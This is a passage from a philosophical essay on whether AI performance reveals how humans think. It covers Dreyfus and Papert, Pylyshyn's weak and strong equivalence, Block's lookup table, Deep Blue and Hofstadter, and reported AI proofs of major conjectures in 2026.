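- Psychological: the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
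- Epistemological: formal rules can express everything that people know, whether or not people follow those rules.
- Ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus rejected the biological assumption based on evidence from neurophysiology. A nerve impulse is all-or-nothing, but if the rate of impulses carries the information, the brain works with a continuous quantity.

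His discussion of the next two assumptions includes his most useful argument against conclusion 2. Astronomers predict where Mars will be by solving differential equations that describe its motion, but Mars does not solve them. Likewise, a rule can describe how cyclists stay upright by riding in a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists do not consciously follow this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they follow it unconsciously. The rule describes what cyclists achieve, but not what goes on in their brains or minds.

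A formula that gives the right output for every input describes what a system does. To show that the system uses the formula, we also need evidence that it goes through the formula's steps, because different processes can have the same outputs. For example, a slide rule and a digital computer can both find the square root of 2, but the computer performs a series of operations on binary digits, while the user of the slide rule lines up a mark and reads off a length.

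Dreyfus also gave an example from chemistry. A digital computer might need centuries to solve the equations that describe how a certain chemical solution reaches equilibrium, yet the solution reaches it in moments. Nobody would infer that the liquid is an extremely fast computer or that it has found a clever shortcut. Dreyfus thought psychologists made this same inference when they credited chess masters with unconscious rules of thumb.

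The argument shows that conclusion 2 does not follow from conclusion 1, however accurate the program's answers are. Conclusion 2 could still be true, since a child doing long division does follow the rules that describe the result. Newell and Simon also compared the program's steps with what people said while working, a kind of evidence that astronomers do not have for Mars.

Dreyfus replied that the steps did not match well enough. Newell and Simon had reported five exceptions when they compared the General Problem Solver with one person, and Dreyfus likened this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for psychology, where even good theories have exceptions. His better reply concerned steps that the program took but the person had not mentioned. Newell and Simon supposed that the person had taken these steps unconsciously,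 but the main support for this was the success of programs like theirs, which was the evidence in dispute.

### Rules for applying rules

A researcher who only wants to build an intelligent machine can give up the psychological assumption and keep the epistemological one. It doesn't matter whether cyclists follow the rule, as long as a robot can. Dreyfus answered with an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that a situation falls under it. If that takes another rule, the second rule needs a third, and so on without end.

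People escape the regress because, at some point, how to apply the rule is obvious to someone involved in the situation. Dreyfus conceded that computers escape it too, because their builders make them respond directly to fixed inputs, such as the holes in a punched card. The argument therefore depends on the ontological assumption that the world comes in pieces whose meaning is fixed in advance.

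Dreyfus thought that everyday knowledge does not break down into facts that make sense in isolation. To recognise something as a chair is to understand how it relates to people who get tired, have bodies that bend in certain places and live with furniture, and these facts don't make sense on their own either. The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant and gave being at home as an example. Dreyfus pointed out that someone can be at home while standing in the back garden, and that very different arrangements of matter can amount to the same situation.

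These examples are good evidence that a list of a chair's properties leaves out most of what people know about chairs. They are weaker evidence about what a computer can do, because a machine might start from inputs with no fixed meaning, such as points of light or letters, and learn to treat them differently in different contexts.

### Body, needs and skill

Dreyfus traced our grasp of situations partly to our bodies. We see the parts of a thing according to the whole we expect. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is wax, and like moisture if we think it is fresh. He held that such expectation belongs to a body ready to handle things, not just to a brain. Descartes had inferred from the limits of machines that people have an immaterial soul. Dreyfus answered that modern computers have far more possible states than Descartes imagined. He suggested that computers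 lack an "involved, self-moving, material body" rather than an immaterial soul. He had no objection in principle to an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like ours.

Needs matter too, because they determine what is relevant. In the RAND paper, Dreyfus described needs as often beginning with a vague feeling that something is wrong. We learn what we needed only when we find something that relieves the feeling. A programmer cannot supply such a goal in advance, because it is not yet definite. Simon had granted that Darwin's goal was also vague, but he still counted Darwin's work as problem solving.

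Dreyfus later gave a more detailed account of skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician. They described five stages, which driving illustrates:

1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that take experience to notice, such as the sound of the engine.
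3. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and ignores whatever has no bearing on them.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. An expert sees what to do as well, and eases off the accelerator without deliberating.

On this account, people mainly use rules as beginners and leave them behind as they become experts. An obvious objection is that experts still follow the rules but no longer notice them. The Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, add up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own, which suggests that a strong player can manage without much conscious calculation. But the experiment tested only one player, and it cannot show whether he was following rules unconsciously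 or following none. The result also fits Simon's view that experts recognise familiar patterns.

### Papert's reply

The five-stage model relies heavily on how people experience their own skill, a kind of evidence Papert had already warned against in his 1968 memo. He observed that when we look at a clear blue sky, we see no sign of the separate receptors in the retina. Similarly, a chess player may feel that they see the whole board at once even if the brain processes it piece by piece. Dreyfus's description of the experience can therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence about the mechanism.

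Papert also accused Dreyfus of a "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of comparing machines with people who never miss anything. Dreyfus had discussed betting on horses. A horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and there is no end to such possibilities. A machine that examined them all would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people leave things out too, and sometimes do worse than other people as a result. The example does not show that machines fall short of ordinary human judgement, which is what Dreyfus needed to establish.

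Another of Papert's objections was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm, or his own inability to think of one, as proof that there was none. For example, Dreyfus argued that a computer could not settle the meaning of a word from its context, because the context consists of other words whose meanings also need settling. Papert compared this with a pair of equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

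Neither equation alone gives the value of $x$ or $y$, but together they give $x = 100$ and $y = 1$. Things that depend on each other are not in themselves a problem for a computer. But someone had to write the equations, and Dreyfus's complaint that programmers did the insightful part in advance still applies to that step.

Dreyfus's use of the Müller-Lyer illusion was less successful. In this illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He said that a machine scanning the figure point by point would perceive the lines as equal. Papert reported that some existing programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do, though he did not claim that the cause was the same.

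Papert also thought that Dreyfus had ignored the size of the machines. Even if the tasks were too hard for the computers of the 1950s, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. Papert asked whether a program played chess badly because it was a computer or because it was an "ignorant computer". The same question applies to some of Dreyfus's own evidence. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus discussed a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of 50 or 60 words. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague at MIT, estimated that it contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. The failures of such a small program are weak evidence about the limits of all computers.

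The best-known episode in the dispute was a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert later arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game alongside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert wondered whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong chess program was about to appear. The defeat is not evidence about how people play, since Dreyfus could have zeroed in on parts of the board throughout the game and still lost.

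Papert said he would say relatively little about Dreyfus's picture of people, and he regarded the feeling that one's own thinking is indeterminate as irrelevant to engineers. His reply seriously undermines Dreyfus's claim about machines. It also weakens the introspective evidence for Dreyfus's claim about people, but offers no evidence that people do follow rules.

### After neural networks

The leading language programs now choose their words using neural networks instead of rules written by programmers. Training adjusts a network's weights little by little to improve its outputs. Dreyfus had allowed for this possibility in 1972, when he wrote that if the brain were a network of randomly connected neurons, there might be no series of rule-governed steps that described its activity at the level of thought. He also granted that a network might conceivably recognise a melody, if any device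 could.

A computer that runs a network still follows rules, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers, not rules about verbs, chairs or rooks. Dreyfus's argument about the planets also applies to language models. An exact mathematical description of a language model does not show that the model follows rules of English, just as the equations of motion do not show that Mars does mathematics.

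Dreyfus said that digital computers could make no headway with non-formal activities such as everyday language. This is false, because language models run on digital computers. He also said that researchers would not master language by writing down facts and rules for handling them, and so far he has been right. In the RAND paper, he quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus expected that such a machine could not be digital, but today's neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well and run on digital hardware.

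Dreyfus welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s as an alternative to rules. But in a 1988 essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do. They thought it would have to share our sense of what matters, which would require needs and a body like ours. He also told a story about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned differences in the light. The story may be a legend, but networks can learn the wrong feature.

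Language models support Dreyfus's view of context. One of his examples in 1972 was "The idea is in the pen", which breaks the usual rules for "in" but makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and adjusts the list layer by layer, using the words before it. This works without a fixed meaning for "pen" or a programmer's list of its possible uses. The process is close to what Dreyfus said a skilled speaker does, and it also supports Papert's point that mutual dependence need not stop a computer.

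Language models count against Dreyfus's claim that using human knowledge requires a body. A model that has learned only from text has never sat in a chair or felt tired, yet it can explain why a tired person wants a chair. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the model borrowed this knowledge from people who learned it by living in bodies. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than his, because it requires a body only to produce the knowledge.

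Networks also weaken Simon's argument from parsimony. It was more persuasive when search guided by rules of thumb was the only mechanism anyone had shown to work on problems of that kind. Now that networks can handle language without explicit rules for it, parsimony gives much less reason to credit experts with unconscious rules. It doesn't follow that an expert's brain works like one of these networks. That claim would be conclusion 2 applied to a different machine, and it would need its own evidence about people.

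## The view that equal performance does not reveal the process behind it

Dreyfus denied that skilled people follow rules. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree and believe that minds compute, but they too regard a program's success as weak evidence about how people do the same task. For example, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* that thinking is literally computation. But many different computations give the same answers, so a program that matches a person's answers may be carrying out a different computation.

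### Two ways to add

Two people can add 47 and 38 in different ways. One uses the method taught in school. She adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 85. The other starts at 47 and counts up 38 times (48, 49, 50 and so on) until he reaches 85. Both methods give the right answer for any two whole numbers, but they share almost no steps.

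Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The cognitive scientists Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two clocks that look identical from the outside, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock won't show you how the clockwork one works.

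The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a case in which the two procedures are almost the same. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. This rule would produce those outputs:

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

For inputs 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, which leaves only $n$. For 6, the brackets multiply to 120, and adding 6 gives 126. A second rule ends with $+\,(2n - n)$ instead of $+\,n$ and always gives the same outputs as the first. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who used this example, was inclined to accept both rules as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that the rules describe different sequences of internal states, and the computer goes through only one of them.

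The example also shows how little a few tests can establish. Someone who had tried only the inputs 1 to 5 would have thought the computer repeated whatever it received.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn called a program and a person weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through corresponding steps in between. The hardware does not matter, so two makes of computer running the same program are strongly equivalent. Conclusion 2, that people do the task by a similar procedure, requires something close to strong equivalence.

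Simon compared his programs' steps with what people said as they worked. But people cannot report most of what goes on in their heads, so psychologists also measure how long they take. Someone who adds by counting up needs 38 steps for 47 + 38 but only 3 for 47 + 3, and should be much slower on the first sum. The difference should be smaller for someone who adds in columns. In his 1998 class notes *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast, and why it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1. To answer, we have to describe the calculator's method, including whether it has some answers stored in advance.

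Buller describes a well-known experiment of this kind, which the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1966. Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later he showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they were going through it in memory. They seemed to go through the whole list every time, even though it would have been more sensible to stop at the right digit. If they had stopped there, they should have answered faster when the digit was near the start of the list, but its position made no difference.

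Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure. The times do not settle the matter completely, because people might instead check all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them. The times do rule out a search that stops at the right digit, which the correct answers alone could not do.

Mistakes often reveal more about the process than correct answers do. A person who adds in columns and forgets to carry will say that 47 + 38 is 75, while a person who counts up and loses their place is more likely to say 84 or 86.

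Pylyshyn also asked whether a person's beliefs could change the result. Every program is made up of basic operations built into the system that runs it, and he called the set of these operations the functional architecture. According to the blog note *Cognitive penetrability criterion* (2006), his test is that if beliefs affect a performance, the performance is not due to the basic operations. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal, so the illusion may well come from a fixed part of the visual system.

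In experiments on mental imagery in the 1970s, people memorised a map and then took longer to move their attention between places that were further apart on it. This seemed to show that the brain stores images in a picture-like form. Pylyshyn suspected that people were imagining themselves travelling, which they knew takes longer over greater distances. When he asked them for the compass direction from one place to another, distance did not affect their response times. Response times can therefore reflect what people know about the world as well as how their minds work.

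Buller sees a deeper problem with timing evidence. The number of steps in a program predicts how long a person will take only if we know how long the brain needs for each kind of step. He argues that timing cannot favour one program over another unless each kind of state in the program corresponds to a kind of brain state. If he is right, psychologists cannot use multiple realisability as a reason to ignore the brain, because they need to study it to find out which program it is running.

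### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary machine to try to refute the view that the process doesn't matter because being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly. Like John Searle's Chinese room, the machine is meant to show that good answers are not enough.

Block imagines a team of programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are always sensible. They might base those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it discards the conversations that do not continue that way and picks again from the rest. Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing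 test, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first to move, then makes the same move against the second. He copies the second grandmaster's answer back to the first, and so on. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but every good move comes from one of his opponents.

Block's machine is also an odd case of a computationally simple procedure. The program is very short, but the memory it needs is enormous. Block gives a rough count. He takes an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives

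$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at a much larger number. He limits the interrogator to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words, and estimates that this still allows about $10^{367}$ different messages. With 50 exchanges in an hour, the table needs about $10^{18{,}350}$ entries. (McDermott's own figure is $10^{17{,}500}$, apparently a slip in multiplication, but nothing depends on it.)

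In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test a machine could pass by looking up memorized replies. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space far smaller than an atom), would hold enough replies for a 37-second test. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals also take time to cross the memory, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a memory a mile in radius and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the machine would run out of replies in under six seconds.

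Block expected this kind of objection and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. Some people in artificial intelligence might add the requirement that an intelligent system manage without such an explosion of possibilities. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the requirement is about what happens inside the system.

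This argument works well against a definition, but it doesn't help much with evidence about real machines. If Shieber is right, no real machine that keeps up a conversation for an hour is only looking up its replies in a complete table. Good performance can therefore be evidence about the process, because it rules out one way of producing the replies.

### Does the table smuggle in intelligence?

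McDermott also objects that the replies come from people. If actors invent Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, the interrogator is talking to the actors. If they work one exchange ahead, recording a reply to everything the interrogator might type next, the interrogator is still talking to them, with a short delay. They could work two exchanges ahead, then three, until they had recorded replies for the whole hour before it began. McDermott finds no point at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors. He concludes that a table written by people only relays their minds and should not count as a machine passing the test.

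He then describes a way to make the table without any actors. He imagines a program that really is as intelligent as Aunt Bertha. Software that speeds up programs often replaces a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats, with a longer series of separate instructions that does exactly the same thing. If the conversation can last only an hour, enough rewriting of this kind would eventually turn the whole program into Block's table. McDermott can't find a point in this process at which the program would stop being intelligent. He argues that Block hasn't ruled out the possibility that the table is as intelligent as the program it came from.

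Block could reply that gradual changes can add up to a real difference. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, although no single loss made him bald. Block could also say that the thinking happened during the rewriting, when the software worked out all the replies, and that the finished table only plays them back.

McDermott describes how to turn one process into a very different one with the same outputs, so the argument does not help anyone who wants to infer a process from its outputs, whoever is right about intelligence. The original program works out what to say about the weather, while the table finds a line that is already there, which makes the two weakly but not strongly equivalent.

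### Affirming the consequent

Nobody will ever build Block's table, but researchers do compare real models with people and draw conclusions about the brain. Guest and Martin examine how they do this in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses computer models to explain how the brain produces thought and behaviour. They find that its papers often seem to rely on an argument like this:

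1. If a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
2. This model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false, because a model can get the same results by a different mechanism. The reverse is true, that if a model does what humans do, its results will correlate with theirs. But inferring from such a correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Dreyfus gives the example of Mars, which appears where it would if it solved the equations of motion, although it doesn't solve any.

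Guest and Martin also doubt that researchers believe the first premise. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who believed the premise would have to treat this failure as evidence that the network's earlier match with people was not genuine, but they usually suggest changing the network's training or design instead. Scientists often have good reason to repair a theory when a prediction fails, but if they count every match in a model's favour and respond to every mismatch by adjusting the model, they are not really testing it.

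### How much a match can show

Affirming the consequent is a mistake in deductive logic, but scientists rarely prove theories by deduction. They judge how well the evidence supports a theory. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, which is common in science, has the same logical form as the fallacy. The best reply to them is that equal performance can make a shared process more probable without proving it.

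Suppose that psychologists know of ten processes by which people might do a task, and that a program uses one of them. Before any tests, they give each process a 10% chance of being the human one. They then find that the program's results match people's. If people use the program's process, a match was certain. Suppose that $m$ of the other nine processes would also have led to a match, and that the rest would not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that people and the program share a process:

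$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.1m} = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

| Other processes that would also have matched ($m$) | Probability of a shared process after the match |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

Psychologists learn nothing from a match between the program and people if all the other processes would have matched too. This is the case with correct answers in addition, because every method that works gives 85. If the program and the people both tend to answer 75, that is much better evidence, since few methods produce that mistake. Buller likewise says that data are relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour at least one over another.

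The table assumes that the psychologists have thought of every possible process, which they rarely have. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that people use some process not on the list, and that such a process would produce a match half the time. Each of the ten known processes now starts at 5%. If only one of the program's nine known rivals would also have matched, the probability of a shared process after the match is

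$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 14\%$$

instead of 50%. The match has still nearly tripled the probability, but a different process remains far more likely. Guest and Martin have a similar worry. They note that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that their field does not have them yet.

Training can also make a match between a model and people less informative. If engineers train a model to reproduce people's answers, it will tend to match those answers however people arrive at them. In laboratory comparisons, a match is more informative when nobody trained the model to produce it.

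### The opposite mistake

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for concluding that a machine cannot really do a task because it works differently from people. They define competence as a system's ability to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. By that definition, a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way.

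Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small neural networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised the examples in their training data. They then developed a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle and combines them using trigonometry. Children don't learn to add hours this way, but the method works on sums the network has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf note that the memorised answers could keep interfering with the general method until further training removed them.

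Block would agree that a process unlike ours can be competent, although he is best known for insisting that the process matters. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and then learn that their minds work quite differently from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out only some processes as unintelligent, such as looking up every reply.

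Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a lookup table lacks competence because it cannot deal with new cases. This is right for a table of memorised sums, which fails on any sum it does not contain. It is less clear for Block's table, which by design contains a reply to everything an interrogator could type within the hour. We need Block's own explanation of what is wrong with that table, which is that the replies are someone else's work. New cases are still a good test for any machine that could exist, because no real table could cover every conversation.

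A critic who says that a machine has skipped an important step should therefore be able to say what the machine cannot do as a result. Devereaux could do this, because ChatGPT had missed the dispute between the two books on Roman strategy. If a later model explains that dispute correctly and answers new questions about it, a critic who still denies that it understands the books will need a reason beyond the fact that historians work differently.

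## The view that the task was simple and the person was not: chess and mathematics

A critic who cannot name anything a machine fails to do may still say that the task never required the human capacity. The philosopher Keith Gunderson made this reply to Turing in *The Imitation Game* (1964). He recalled the American ballad of John Henry, who hammered steel into rock to make railway tunnels and raced against a steam drill. John Henry wins the race, then dies of the effort. Gunderson wrote that the drill outlasted John Henry in the end, which proved that "muscles were not needed for digging railway tunnels", not that the drill had muscles.

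On this view, a machine's success supports conclusion 1 and nothing stronger. We learn something about tunnels from the steam drill, but John Henry still used his muscles. Gunderson imagined a version of Turing's game in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in the wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator guesses whether that person is a man or a woman. A box that drops a rock on the foot might fool the interrogator just as often, but nobody would conclude that rocks are able to imitate people.

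The argument assumes that the machine does the task and that it lacks the capacity. We can check that a drill has no muscles by looking inside, because we know what a muscle is apart from its use in tunnels. We have no comparable description of judgement or understanding, so someone who is certain that a task requires understanding can take the machine's success as proof that it understands. Claude Shannon anticipated this choice in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), writing that a skilful chess machine would force us either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

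### How Deep Blue beat Kasparov

Chess seemed to require general intelligence. It has far too many possible games to work through, and strong players plan, weigh one advantage against another and learn from their losses, abilities they also use outside chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

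In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that the computer typically examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. It followed each line of play for some number of moves and scored the final position on features such as the king's safety. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each player would choose their best move.

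Speed alone would not have been enough. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead for each player means examining

$$30^{12} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{17}$$

sequences, which would take 84 years at 200 million a second. Chess programs avoid most of this work with a rule called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose that a program has found one sound move and is examining another. As soon as it finds a reply that wins its queen for nothing, it can drop that move without looking at the opponent's other replies. If the program always tries the best moves first, it needs only about $2 \times 30^6$, or 1.5 billion, sequences. It then reaches the same decision in about seven seconds.

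Grandmasters also helped to prepare Deep Blue's openings and adjust its scoring. But the finished machine could not even play draughts, and its designers could say exactly how it chose its moves. Gunderson's second premise is therefore nearly as safe for Deep Blue as for the drill, at least if the capacity is general intelligence.

The machine's moves alone could suggest humanlike thought. In 1996 Kasparov lost a game to an earlier version, and he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. The machine had given up a pawn in a way that struck him as very human. He later learned that it had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later.

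### Hofstadter changes his mind twice

Douglas Hofstadter, one of the critics of BACON, predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He said such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

After Kasparov's loss in 1996, Hofstadter told Bruce Weber of the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not. Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, he said, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess". In 2013 he told James Somers of *The Atlantic* that we learn nothing about how people play chess from Deep Blue's good play.

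Ten years later, a podcast interviewer asked Hofstadter how language models had affected his view of human thought. He answered that perhaps the human mind was not as "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He had thought machines would need hundreds of years to come near it. He was also astonished that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

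Hofstadter could have said that language models bypass deep thinking too, but their breadth is one reason not to. Chess may have its own shortcut, but a program that converses, translates and writes poems would need either many shortcuts or one that works almost everywhere. It is hard to say how a shortcut that general would differ from thinking. The machinery also seems to have mattered to Hofstadter. He said that human creativity comes from the brain's hardware, which he described as neural nets. On that description, a language model has something in common with a brain that Deep Blue did not.

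The evidence about people had not changed between 2013 and 2023. By the standard Hofstadter applied to Deep Blue, a model's fluency is not evidence of how people talk until someone shows that people do it in a similar way. His remark is easier to defend as a claim about what is possible. If a one-way network can produce fluent language, then fluency is no longer a reason to believe that the mind must be impenetrably complex, though there may be other reasons. The description "one-way" needs care, because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a long answer takes thousands of passes.

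### Moving the goalposts

Hofstadter's remarks about Deep Blue could pass for an example of the AI effect, since he stopped treating chess as a sign of thought once a machine played it well. He had described the effect himself in 1979 as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People who complain about the effect accuse sceptics of changing the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it.

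In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) criticizes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, and promise to reconsider when it does the next thing. He proposes imagining that the latest news was sent back twenty years, and asking whether you would have agreed then that it looked like the start of an AI takeoff. If so, he argues, you have to agree now.

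This test is good for catching people who forget what they used to say, but it is too strict as a general rule for judging capacities. If Hofstadter had heard in 1979 of Deep Blue's victory, he would have concluded that the machine had general intelligence. He would have been wrong, because he would not have known from the news how the machine worked.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it can be reasonable to revise a criterion once, and why it is harder to justify doing so repeatedly. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that a task requires a certain capacity, and gives a new machine a 1% chance of having that capacity. A machine with the capacity will certainly succeed. A machine without it can succeed only if the task does not require it, and even then has only a 20% chance of finding a shortcut. If the machine succeeds, the probability that it has the capacity is

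$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 34\%$$

The task probably had a shortcut (66%), so this person has good reason to doubt the criterion. But they can't keep giving the machine a 1% chance of having the capacity. If it then succeeds at a second task with the same starting odds, that chance rises from 34% to about 96%. This assumes that a shortcut to one task doesn't help with the other. The figure would be lower if one shortcut worked on both, and the calculation would start again if someone looked inside the machine and found the shortcut, as people could with Deep Blue.

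Revising a criterion is learning when the person has found out something about the task or the machine's method, beyond the fact that the machine succeeded. The new criterion must also apply to people. If chess does not require general intelligence, a child's chess trophies are weaker evidence that she has it. The person should also say what a machine would have to do next, and accept the result if a machine does it. A revision is evasion when the machine's success is the only reason for it, or when no machine could meet the new criterion whatever it did.

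Hofstadter handled this well. He admitted his mistake about chess, and the way Deep Blue worked gave him a reason to change his standard for machine intelligence. When machines became fluent in language, which he had thought far out of reach, he did not change the standard again.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a harder case, because many people regarded proving a famous conjecture as the clearest sign of deep thought. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Haggstrom (2026) recalls in *On chess and mathematics* that the announcement made his blog post about AI's progress in mathematics obsolete after nine days.

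The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid have slightly more than $n$ such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, the number stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed this limit.

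In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in finite time if an outside force acts on it. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced an AI-assisted proof that this can happen without an outside force.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to $n$ is very close to the number expected if each whole number $x$ had an independent $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime. For $n$ = 1,000,000, adding up those chances gives about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that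 the error never grows much faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 in this example.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

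Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables too, the two differ only in some minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an $n \times n$ table in a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of $n$. The conjecture says that no such method exists for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

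$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

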